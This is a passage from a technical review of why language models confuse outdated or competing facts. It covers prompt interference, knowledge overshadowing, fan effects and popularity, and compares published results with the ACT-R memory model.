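On simpler questions, recent models do much better. When Guo and colleagues gave a single variable 256 old values, GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly. GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of the 36, even though it could reason briefly before answering. In a set of booking and scheduling problems with changing requirements, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that contained the full history. Their other responses were invalid or incomplete. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra read 50 of their conversations, each with one or four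 old values, to check that they were unambiguous. It gave the current value in all 50.

Strong models from 2026 still often failed their hardest test. Each log in it listed 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots in a warehouse or a software system, and the model had to name the item in one slot after the last operation. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18 and ran out of space in another nine. Both were right in all 40 when they saw only the final state.

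Guo and colleagues treat these failures as a more complex form of the same problem, but the logs require more than retrieval. An entry records that the contents of certain slots changed places, without naming the items. The model has to follow a chain of moves to work out what each slot holds, and one slip can make the answer wrong even without competition from old values. The logs are therefore weaker evidence of interference than the simple updates, which GPT-5 handled without error. No scores for 2026 models on the original test with 46 keys appear to be public, so it is unclear whether reporting many keys at once still causes errors.

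### Attempts to remove the interference

People can reduce interference from earlier items when an experimenter tells them to disregard those items. Wang and Sun tried this with language models by inserting instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" before the final part of the stream. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than ten points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. In a test with 20 updates per key, the errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Telling the models to pay close attention to what followed, or announcing a new session, also helped little. When prompts asked where the answers would be, the models correctly replied that they would be at the end of the stream, but were no better at finding them.

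One trick worked fairly well. Wang and Sun interrupted the stream 120 updates before the end with a made-up exchange in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant answered. The next message presented the remaining updates as a new task. With this trick, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45, though accuracy still declined as the number of updates grew. The trick also weakens the influence of everything before the interruption, including information that a later question might need.

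Guo and colleagues used a program that identified the current and old values in the prompt and adjusted the network's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes, to favour the current one. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 41.7% to 88.6%. Restating the current value just before the question instead raised it to 65.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B the reminder worked better, giving 99.3% accuracy compared with 95.2% for the adjustment. Both methods need a program that has already identified the current value, and such a program could answer the question itself.

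Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposed SleepGate, a remedy that learns which values are outdated. It is inspired by how the brain weakens some memories during sleep. One added module flags stored items that a later item seems to replace. A second gives each item a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network should retain it. The network then processes the prompt again with less attention to low-scoring items. A score of 0.01 divides an item's weight by about ten billion.

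Xie tested the method in March 2026 on a very small network with four layers and about 793,000 weights, updating only one key at a time. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of an ordinary network that kept everything in memory.

| Number of values | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate | 82.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary network | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

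SleepGate works well up to ten values, but its performance then drops quickly. With 30 values, 62% of its answers were outdated. The ordinary network was right only 8% of the time even with a single value, when nothing could interfere. It had evidently not learned the task, so the difference between the rows does not measure how much interference SleepGate removed.

Xie explains the decline in large models by assuming that they attend equally to all n values of a key, which would make them right 1/n of the time. With 12 values, they would be right 8% of the time, but GPT-4.1 is right 82% of the time in Wang's example. Large models evidently already favour the current value, and Xie has not shown that SleepGate would improve them further.

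The most dependable remedy so far is to leave old values out of the prompt. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the larger models made no errors in long prompts without old values, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made none when they saw only the final state of the logs. A developer can keep the current values in an ordinary database and put only those in the prompt. The model then cannot answer questions about earlier values unless the developer supplies them separately.

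## Models trained on controlled data: common facts that displace rare ones

Competing facts in a model's weights are harder to count than competing values in a prompt, because outsiders rarely know how often the training text stated each fact. Some researchers solve this by writing the training text themselves.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models on sets of statements that never contradicted one another, but the models still combined parts of them into false statements (*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2024). They called the cause knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association displaces a rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues later proposed a formula for how often this happens (*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, 2025).

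### The singer from North Korea

Suppose a common set and a rare set of statements share most of their words, but each set has its own answer. Only a short part of each statement distinguishes the two sets. Overshadowing occurs when the model ignores that part and gives the common set's answer to a prompt from the rare set.

In the 2025 paper's example, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. The distinguishing part is "singer", and the other six words could equally introduce a politician. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case with three quantities:

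- Relative popularity is P = m/n, where m and n are the numbers of statements in the common and rare sets. If the training text had 50 statements about politicians that ended with Kim's name and five about singers that ended with a singer's name, P would be 10.
- Relative length is L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens. Here it is (6 + 1)/1 = 7.
- The relative hallucination rate is R = HR/RR. HR is how often the model gives the common answer to prompts from the rare set, and RR is how often it gives that answer to prompts from the common set, where it is correct. If the model named Kim for 45% of singer prompts and 90% of politician prompts, R would be 50%.

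A model that completely ignored the distinguishing word would name Kim equally often for both kinds of prompt, so R would be 100% whatever P was. R therefore measures how much the model ignores that word. It doesn't count errors in which the model gives a third answer.

### Measured rates

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned released models on invented facts, with 10 to 100 common statements for every rare one. The questions were about when or where an event happened, a person's gender, or who was not known for something. Another dataset consisted of random tokens, so the models could have no prior knowledge of it. The table shows R in percent for some of the models. Pythia is a family of open research models, and the sizes are numbers of weights.

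| Task | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of event | Pythia 410M | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Time of event | Llama 2 7B | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Place of event | Pythia 410M | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| Place of event | Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Gender | Llama 2 7B | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Negation | Llama 2 7B | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
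| Random tokens | Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Random tokens | Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Random tokens | Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

The rate rises with the ratio in every row. The models had seen the rare statements in training, so missing data cannot explain the errors.

Evidence from ordinary training text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo, a model whose training text is public, for "outstanding female AI scientists", and its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, so OLMo may have had nothing to recall. A request for male nurses is a better example because the text contained 5,124 mentions of them and 112,177 of female nurses.

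The 2025 experiments used random tokens again, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, relative lengths of up to 100, and models from 160 million to 13 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues varied one quantity at a time and usually set P and L to 5 when they were not varying them. They found that R followed

R(P) = α log(P/P꜀), R(L) = β log(L/L꜀), R(S) = γ log(S/S꜀)

where S is the model's size and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. P꜀ is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Each doubling of P, L or S thus adds a fixed number of percentage points. These are three separate formulas, and Zhang and colleagues do not give one for what happens when two of the quantities change together.

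The paper describes these models as trained from scratch, but the training details in its appendix are for fine-tuning and mention fine-tuning Llama 2 on the random tokens. Some of the larger models may therefore have started from their released weights.

Zhang and colleagues then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The average error was 8.0% of the actual rate, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 50% would be 46% or 54%. This accuracy is surprising given the 2024 results, in which Llama 2's rate at 10:1 was 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on event times. Using the first figure to predict the second would have given an error of 72%. The 2025 predictions came from new runs, and differences in length between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

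The effect of size is the least certain part of the law. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the average rate across the four ratios was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for one about 18 times larger, but it barely changed among the sizes in between. Much of the apparent effect comes from comparing Pythia with Llama 2 and Mistral, which also differ in design and earlier training. Larger released models usually recall more facts, so the claim that errors rise with size would need strong evidence.

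Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as generalisation that goes too far. A model that sees many different statements with the same answer learns that their shared words predict that answer, and applies this to the exceptions too. In 2024 they tested this explanation by increasing weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and often improves generalisation, and found that the hallucination rate rose.

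They also derived an upper bound on the model's error for the common set, which includes the term

√(log(1/δ) / 2m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The term shrinks as m grows, which fits the idea that the model generalises better from more examples. But it shrinks with the square root of m, not the logarithm, and the bound concerns the common statements. It does not predict how often the model will get the rare ones wrong.

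### What the ratio varies

One training set in the place task has five events with the answer "Dubai" and one with the answer "Istanbul". The Dubai events include a composer learning jazz and a survey of an island, and the Istanbul event is a toy company moving its headquarters. The six events have no person or company in common, only the question "Where was this event location?"

Raising P adds statements with the common answer but keeps the number of competing answers at two. The experiments therefore test the effect of the two answers' relative frequency, not the effect of an entity's fan (the number of facts associated with it). They are relevant to a person with one heavily reported fact and one obscure fact, but provide little evidence about a person with fifty equally frequent facts.

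In ACT-R, too, the logarithm of relative popularity matters, because the strength of an association depends on ln P(fact given cue). If the shared words are the cue, the common answer has probability m/(m + n) and the rare one has probability n/(m + n), so their strengths differ by ln(m/n).

ACT-R applies the logarithm to strength, whereas Zhang and colleagues apply it to the error rate. ACT-R's choice rule turns strengths into probabilities along an S-shaped curve that cannot pass 100%. Suppose the shared words favour Kim by odds of P to 1, and "singer" favours the right answer by 10 to 1. The odds of an intrusion are then P/10, so its probability is 17% at 2:1, 50% at 10:1 and 91% at 100:1. This curve stays within seven points of a straight line over the tested range, so the two are hard to distinguish in the experiments. They would diverge at higher ratios, because a straight line through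 Llama 2's rates on random tokens at 10:1 and 100:1 reaches 122% at 1,000:1.

ACT-R could account for length through attention. If a person attends equally to all seven words of the prompt, "singer" gets a seventh of the attention, and each additional shared word reduces its influence. Model size has no obvious counterpart in ACT-R.

ACT-R also covers cases with more than two answers. It gives the right fact the same strength whether the cue leads to one rival 100 times or to 100 different rivals once each. Relative popularity is 100 in the first case and 1 for each rival in the second, and the law has no rule for combining the rivals' values. The second case is closer to a large fan, and the overshadowing experiments do not include it.

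### Correcting the answer with CoDA

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge (CoDA), needs no further training. It looks for words in the prompt that have too little effect on the answer and increases their influence.

The method first hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. For each plausible next token y, it calculates

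log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the token hidden)

A token counts as plausible if its probability is at least 1% of the most likely token's. If the likely answers barely depend on the hidden word, or become more likely without it, the model may be neglecting that word. The calculation also gives credit to answers that are plausible only when the word is visible. Once CoDA has identified a neglected word, it ranks the answers by the difference above, so answers that the rest of the prompt would produce anyway lose their advantage.

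For example, Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 50% and a suitable African researcher 20%. When "African" is hidden, those probabilities become 60% and 2%. The log-probability differences are −0.18 and 2.30, so CoDA chooses the African researcher.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with three sets of questions. MemoTrap includes requests to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. NQ-Swap gives the model a passage in which another name has replaced the true answer, and the new name counts as correct. The third set contains the researchers' own overshadowing tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected answer.

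| Test | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowing, event times | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowing, random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 points that Zhang and colleagues highlight are the largest on each test. The improvement on event times is the best evidence about which facts were stored, because the prompt does not contain the right year and a lucky guess is unlikely. Many of the rare facts were evidently in the weights, but stronger associations had overridden them.

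CoDA helps less as P and L rise, and high values of P and L cause the most errors. It had little effect on Llama 2's general ability. The model's score fell from 75.6% to 73.8% on a test of common sense and rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on a set of factual questions.

An earlier version from 2024 reduced the hallucination rate by between 11% and 39% of its original value. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes increased the errors. Some starting rates in that comparison are puzzling. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the rate on random tokens at 100:1 was 47.8%, compared with 99.0% in the main results. Different prompt lengths might explain the gap.

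### Whether overshadowing lasts

The rates above come from the end of training, but overshadowing may be only a stage of learning. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models from scratch on random tokens and measured the rate after every pass through the data. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% and then fell to zero. They used the same standard settings as Zhang and colleagues, a popularity ratio and a relative length of 5.

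Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to how much each set of statements contributes to the model's total error. At first the model gets everything wrong, and the common statements account for most of the error, so training mainly reduces the error on those. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up a larger part of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. On this account, overshadowing persists in released models because training ends before they have learned all the rare facts.

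Larger models went through both stages faster, so they could look worse than small models early in training and better later. This is a serious problem for a law based on one measurement per model. The rate also fell sooner at higher ratios, but this could simply be due to the experiment's design. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, and each statement had six tokens. A text of 2.6 million tokens holds about 72,000 rare statements at 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1, so the model had far fewer exceptions to memorise at the higher ratio.

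Recovery may also be easier with random tokens than with real text. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts written in ordinary language, overshadowing took longer to disappear.

A model can also overlook a short word such as "not" when no common fact competes with the right one. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), a different group, Zhang, Li and Wu, fine-tuned models on invented facts such as the capital of a made-up country. Llama 3 8B gave the right city a much higher probability than other cities, but that probability was almost the same after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The training text had included only positive statements about each capital. When the text instead conveyed the same facts indirectly, through colours assigned to the cities, the model did distinguish "is" from "is not". How a text states a fact can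 therefore matter, as well as how often it does so.

Errors on real facts give the theory mixed support. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40–70% of models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, but only 20–40% appeared with the entity in the question more often than the right answer did. The second comparison is a closer test of overshadowing, and it suggests that most of these errors have some other cause.

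*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. This result counts against the idea that famous names generally displace obscure ones. It does not test the law directly, because the study measured fame by the length, views and external links of each scientist's page, and the more famous scientist was not necessarily the one most associated with the wording of the question.

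### Varying the number of facts per person

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) come closer to testing the effect of fan. They trained models from scratch on invented people, each with a name and between 1 and 50 numbered attributes, such as "ID 7", with random values. Each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Each paragraph named a person once and then listed all their attributes, so people with more facts did not have to be named more often.

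Allen-Zhu and Li measured the models' stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At maximum capacity, models stored at least 2 bits per weight whether each person had one attribute or 50. Storing 50 facts about each of 10,000 people is thus about as efficient as storing one fact about each of 500,000 people.

They found almost perfect recall when the data required no more than 1.8 bits per weight. For a million people with ordinary biographies (birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and gender), the facts take up about 47.6 bits per person and the name about 7 more, so a model with roughly 30 million weights would be enough. This agrees with what Ravfogel and colleagues found in small networks with enough capacity.

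However, total storage can hide differences between facts. Allen-Zhu and Li did not report whether wrong answers were other values belonging to the same person. Most wrong answers were of this kind when Ravfogel and colleagues made their networks too small. Allen-Zhu and Li's storage figure is also the highest across many combinations of model size and number of people. To check that models could answer separate questions, they used the ordinary biographies, which all have the same number of facts.

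Frequency had a clearer effect. Peak storage fell to about 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether other training text would displace facts that appeared 100 times. Storage of these facts fell by a factor of up to 20 when seven eighths of the text described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared rarely. It did not fall when the same share of the text described only 1,000 people repeatedly.

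Very common facts therefore do not always displace rarer ones. In the overshadowing experiments, the common facts all had the same answer, so the words they shared became a good predictor of it. The 1,000 people whose facts were repeated had different birthplaces and employers, so a phrase such as "was born in" did not strongly favour any one answer, and the model had to use the name to predict it.

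Later work with such biographies mostly addresses other questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later part of the same series, uses the biographies to compare network designs, and *How do language models learn facts?* gives every person six attributes. A dataset in which everyone has the same number of attributes cannot show whether a model recalls a fact about a person with 50 attributes less reliably than an equally frequent fact about a person with one. That comparison requires both kinds of people in the same training text and a model too small to store everything.

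## Released models: number of facts against number of mentions

In the text that released models learn from, people with many facts about them also get many mentions, and researchers studying a finished model cannot change one without the other. This matters for the main objection to the interference hypothesis, which is that models do best on famous people, when they should do worst on them if a large fan caused many errors.

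Two studies support the objection. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention the relevant entity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that models reliably recall facts only about popular entities.

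*LMEnt* (2025) finds that accuracy depends more closely on how many training passages contain both the subject and the answer than on the subject's page views. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall a fact better the more often it occurs, in every language tested and from early in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an entity's frequency predicts accuracy better than the frequency of the particular form of its name, at least for standard names.

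### Model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker scored 8,913 references against bibliographic databases, and another model scored their relevance. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality score between 0 and 1.

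For 16 models that use all their weights for every token, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of weights and S is the number of papers on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), called a sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives a quality of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 papers and 0.57 on one with a million. It explains 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60), while size alone explains 42%. Among all 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more papers.

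S does not separate frequency from fan. A topic with more papers has more mentions but also more distinct facts, because each paper has its own title, authors and year. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and treat S as a mixture of the two. They assume that additional papers mostly add new facts and do little to reinforce old ones.

The task also favours large topics because any ten real and relevant papers count as correct. A model has about 1.2 million right answers to choose from for climate change but only 32 for rural school dropout. Competing papers can hardly cause errors in such a test, because most of them are right answers too. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, but these scores do not measure how well it would recall one particular paper on climate change.

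The citation counts of correctly recalled papers are better evidence about frequency, because each count concerns a single paper. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-weight version and 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. Papers with fewer citations presumably appear less often in training text, so the larger model seems to need fewer mentions to learn a paper's details.

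### Studies that count facts

Other researchers count facts but use the count to measure popularity. *ComparisonQA* (2024), for example, classifies an entity as "high-frequency" if it has more than 185 relations in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and as "low-frequency" if it has fewer than 107. These relation counts are closer to an entity's fan, the number of facts associated with it, than to how often it is mentioned.

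Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they knew about an entity, then compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. They grouped 600 entities by how many statements each had in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table shows the percentage of reference facts that each model supplied (recall) and the percentage of its statements that the sources supported (precision).

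| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4, recall | GPT-5.4, precision | DeepSeek V3.2, recall | DeepSeek V3.2, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 24.2 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 51.2 |
| 20 to 49 | 28.5 | 74.5 | 27.7 | 51.0 |
| 50 or more | 38.7 | 79.2 | 36.2 | 63.0 |

A third model, Llama 4 Scout, supplied less than 9% of the facts in every group. The other two did best on the entities with the most facts, which is the most direct form of the objection to interference. But those entities presumably also had the most mentions. The reference facts came from Wikipedia and at most 20 other web pages per entity. For a famous entity, such a small sample of what has been written probably contains the most repeated facts. A model asked to list facts can also leave out any it has trouble recalling, which it can't do when asked about one particular fact.

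### When mentions outweigh competitors

In ACT-R, a fact's activation rises with its mentions and falls with the number of competing facts, so a model could do better on famous people even if their many facts interfered with one another. Suppose one person has 2 facts with 50 mentions each, and another has 50 facts with 200 mentions each. The second person has 100 times as many mentions in total, but only four times as many per fact.

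If the mentions are equally old, four times as many raise a fact's base level by ln 4, or 1.39. Having 25 times as many facts weakens the link between the name and each fact by ln 25, or 3.22. This lowers each fact's activation by 3.22W, where W is the share of attention that goes to the name.

| | W = 1/2 | W = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from more mentions per fact (ln 4) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Loss from more facts (W ln 25) | 1.61 | 1.07 |
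| Net effect on activation | about −0.2 | about +0.3 |

A value of 1/2 fits a question with two equally important cues, such as a name and a relation, while a third cue would reduce it to 1/3. With W at 1/2, retrieving a fact about the better-known person takes about 25% longer, and with W at 1/3 it takes about 27% less time. The two effects cancel out when W is about 0.43. In general, with facts of equal frequency,

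change in activation = ln(ratio of mentions per fact) − W ln(ratio of facts)

If mentions per fact grow at least as fast as the number of facts, the better-known person always has the advantage, because W is less than one. Higher accuracy on famous people is therefore compatible with strong interference, but we would also expect it without any interference. Distinguishing the two cases would require comparing entities with different numbers of facts but the same number of mentions per fact.

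In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They found that the number of facts with a given entity as their answer correlates positively with how often the entity's name appears in Wikipedia. This number measures the fan of the answer, but a test of the hypothesis would need the same comparison for the entity in the question.

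The choice rule also predicts that models will make fewer errors about well-known people, but that a larger share of those errors will be intrusions. Mentions spread evenly over all of a person's facts should prevent blanks but not confusion between the facts. Extra practice has the same effect in human learners. If the relation in the question makes the right fact 200 times as strong as each competitor, the chance of an intrusion is 0.5% with one competitor and 20% with 49, however many mentions each fact has.

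### Errors about well-known entities

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". When the model was wrong, they stopped the end of the prompt from using the subject's name and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as driven by associations with the subject. Their example is answering "Chicago" for Obama, who has strong links to Chicago but was born in Honolulu.

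| Wikipedia page views of the subject | Correct | Errors driven by associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Correct answers and association-driven errors both became more common as popularity rose. Association-driven errors made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. The choice rule predicts this, but the evidence is indirect. Page views measure neither the number of facts nor the number of mentions, and an answer can depend on a person's name without being another fact about that person. For example, a model might guess a birthplace from the language a surname comes from.

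The association-driven errors are also harder to detect. Methods that use a model's confidence or internal states to detect errors worked well on the other errors, but did little better than chance at distinguishing association-driven errors from correct answers. When trained to refuse questions that led to the other errors, the model refused 82% of such questions, but when trained on questions that led to association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of those.

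Goyal, Nenkova and Daumé (2023), in *Factual or Contextual?*, tested more directly whether the wrong answers were true facts about the same person. They trained small models to choose the right description of someone in a news article from four options. One wrong option was true of the person but irrelevant to the article, and the other two described other people. For example, in an article about a vote in Hong Kong, a model described Rimsky Yuen with the true but irrelevant option, the Hong Kong Bar Association, instead of Secretary for Justice. When the models were wrong, they more often chose the true but irrelevant description for familiar people and a description of someone else for unfamiliar people.

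Every question had the same number of options of each type, so familiar people's longer public records could not have inflated the number of intrusions. But the models were far smaller than current ones, and the two multiple-choice tests had only 159 and 81 questions.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports how highly models ranked the right answer among all possible next tokens when they were confidently wrong. For common facts, the right answer's median rank was 5 or 6, and it was among the top two in 24–32% of errors. For obscure facts, the median rank was between 16 and 42. We would expect the right answer to lose narrowly if stored facts compete. However, the common and obscure facts came from different sets of questions, and a common word may rank higher than a rare one even if the model does not know the fact.

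Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, argue that popularity itself strains recall. They put each question to Llama 2 models in ten wordings and found that scores varied more between wordings for popular entities. This variation could arise without interference. A model that knows nothing about an obscure film will score zero on all ten wordings, so its scores cannot vary. If answers are either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. It rises from 0.22 at 5% correct to 0.50 at 50%, so better knowledge alone would make the scores vary more.

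Bajpai and colleagues also compared the internal states of Llama 2 70B for questions about different relations, such as a film's director and its producer. These states were more alike for popular entities, as expected if relations interfere with each other, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097).

### Co-occurring words, shared names and lists

If interference causes errors, wrong answers should often appear with the subject more frequently in the training text than right answers do. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training text is public. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J's answer appeared in more documents with the subject than the right answer did. Asked who owns Bell Labs, it answered "Google", which appeared with Bell Labs in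 5,167 documents, while the right answer, "Nokia", appeared with it in 1,744.

This share of errors ranged from 0% when the right answer had the strongest association with the subject to 95% when the two never appeared together. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because when the right answer never appears with the subject, almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with it more often. The other 62% of errors need a different explanation.

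Kang and Choi also found that accuracy rose with the proportion of the subject's documents that contained the right answer. This proportion is close to P(i | j) in ACT-R, the probability of a fact given the cue. A large fan reduces this proportion, but it can also be low because the fact is rare. The result therefore supports the idea that facts compete for a share of the cue, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fan.

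When a name has several meanings, a small advantage can be enough for a model to choose one over the others. When Sedova and colleagues gave no hint about which meaning they intended, models used the right one 85.4% of the time if it was the models' preferred meaning and 74.5% if it was not. Boeing the company has only about 1.5 times as many page views as its founder, William Boeing, yet when asked simply for Boeing's date of birth, the models never took the name to mean the person.

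Some of the names have many more meanings than others. Wikipedia lists an average of about 80 entries per name for abstract names such as "Harmony", and 22 for place names such as "Patagonia". Sedova and colleagues used these counts to explain why models sorted the abstract names less consistently. A useful test of the effect of fan would compare accuracy between names with few and many meanings but similar page views.

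Questions that ask for a list of answers are less informative about interference. Yan and Jia found that Llama 3 8B could name three cities for 73% of countries, but three songs for 13% of artists and three films for 15% of actors. Most countries have many more cities than most actors have films, so if more associated facts simply made recall harder, countries would be the hardest. But more facts also give the model more right answers to choose from, as with the scholarly references. In addition, the countries were better known than many of the artists and actors, and the scoring rejected partial titles such as "Mission: Impossible" for a film with a longer name.

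### Many facts with the same answer

Facts can also share an answer. Thousands of people were born in London, so "London" has a large fan as an answer even if each of those people has a small one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such facts are more fragile. They fine-tuned four open models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, then retested them on connected facts the models had previously gotten right.

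In all four models, facts with high-fan answers were more likely to become wrong than facts with low-fan answers. A model can only forget what it has learned, so including facts the models didn't know could have hidden damage to obscure facts. The researchers avoided this problem by including only facts that the models already knew, but it affects the finding in *LMEnt* that forgetting during training rises with a fact's frequency.

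The damage was so widespread that competition for a particular cue cannot easily explain all of it. In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the facts one link away from the changed fact became wrong, as did 75% of those five links away. Facts with popular answers may also differ from others in their relations or frequency, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that familiarity always protects a fact.

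### Why larger models could recall more and confuse more

According to the law of knowledge overshadowing, a common association is more likely to displace a rare one in larger models. In the study by Smith and colleagues, larger models recalled more. Giordano and Razniewski likewise found that size correlated strongly with a combined score for precision and recall among ten open models (r = 0.81).

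These findings can all be true because they concern different sets of questions. Overall accuracy includes many questions for which a small model has learned neither the right answer nor a competing one. The overshadowing rate covers only questions where a common and a rare association compete, and in those experiments the models had learned both from the training data.

Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly, gives a competitor for 5% and gives an unrelated answer for 75%. For a larger model, the figures might be 50%, 25% and 25%. The larger model is right two and a half times as often. But of its answers that are either correct or a competitor, a third are competitors, compared with a fifth for the small model. The results of Cheang and colleagues show the same pattern, although they compared obscure and popular subjects, not small and large models.

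Some evidence suggests that strong associations still influence larger models. Kang and Choi found that accuracy still depended on co-occurrence in models up to GPT-4, although they had to use GPT-J's public training text as a stand-in for OpenAI's data. In *Popular but Wrong*, models were more confident in a wrong answer about a film's director if that answer often appeared alongside the film. The correlation was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

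In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied how famous the wrong answers were in multiple-choice questions. In one version, all three wrong options were more famous than the right one. Across 22 open models, choosing a famous option then had a strong negative correlation with being right (an average of −0.86 on one set of questions), even in the largest models. But the design made this almost inevitable, because choosing any wrong answer meant choosing a more famous option.

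Accuracy is a fairer measure. Compared with a version with random wrong options, accuracy hardly changed in two small models but fell by six or seven points in two much stronger ones.

| Model | Random wrong options | More famous wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% |

The stronger models may have lost more because they knew more of the right answers to begin with. They still did better than the small models on both versions, so a more accurate model can also be more susceptible to famous competing answers. These results concern how famous each answer is overall. They do not measure how strongly the answer is associated with the question's subject, or the subject's fan (the number of facts associated with that subject).

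Larger models also did worse in the update experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Fine-tuning on a false fact caused the least damage in the smallest model, which has 2 billion weights, while larger models kept making errors about more distant facts. However, the results depend on one training recipe, which may disturb larger models more for reasons unrelated to how they store facts.

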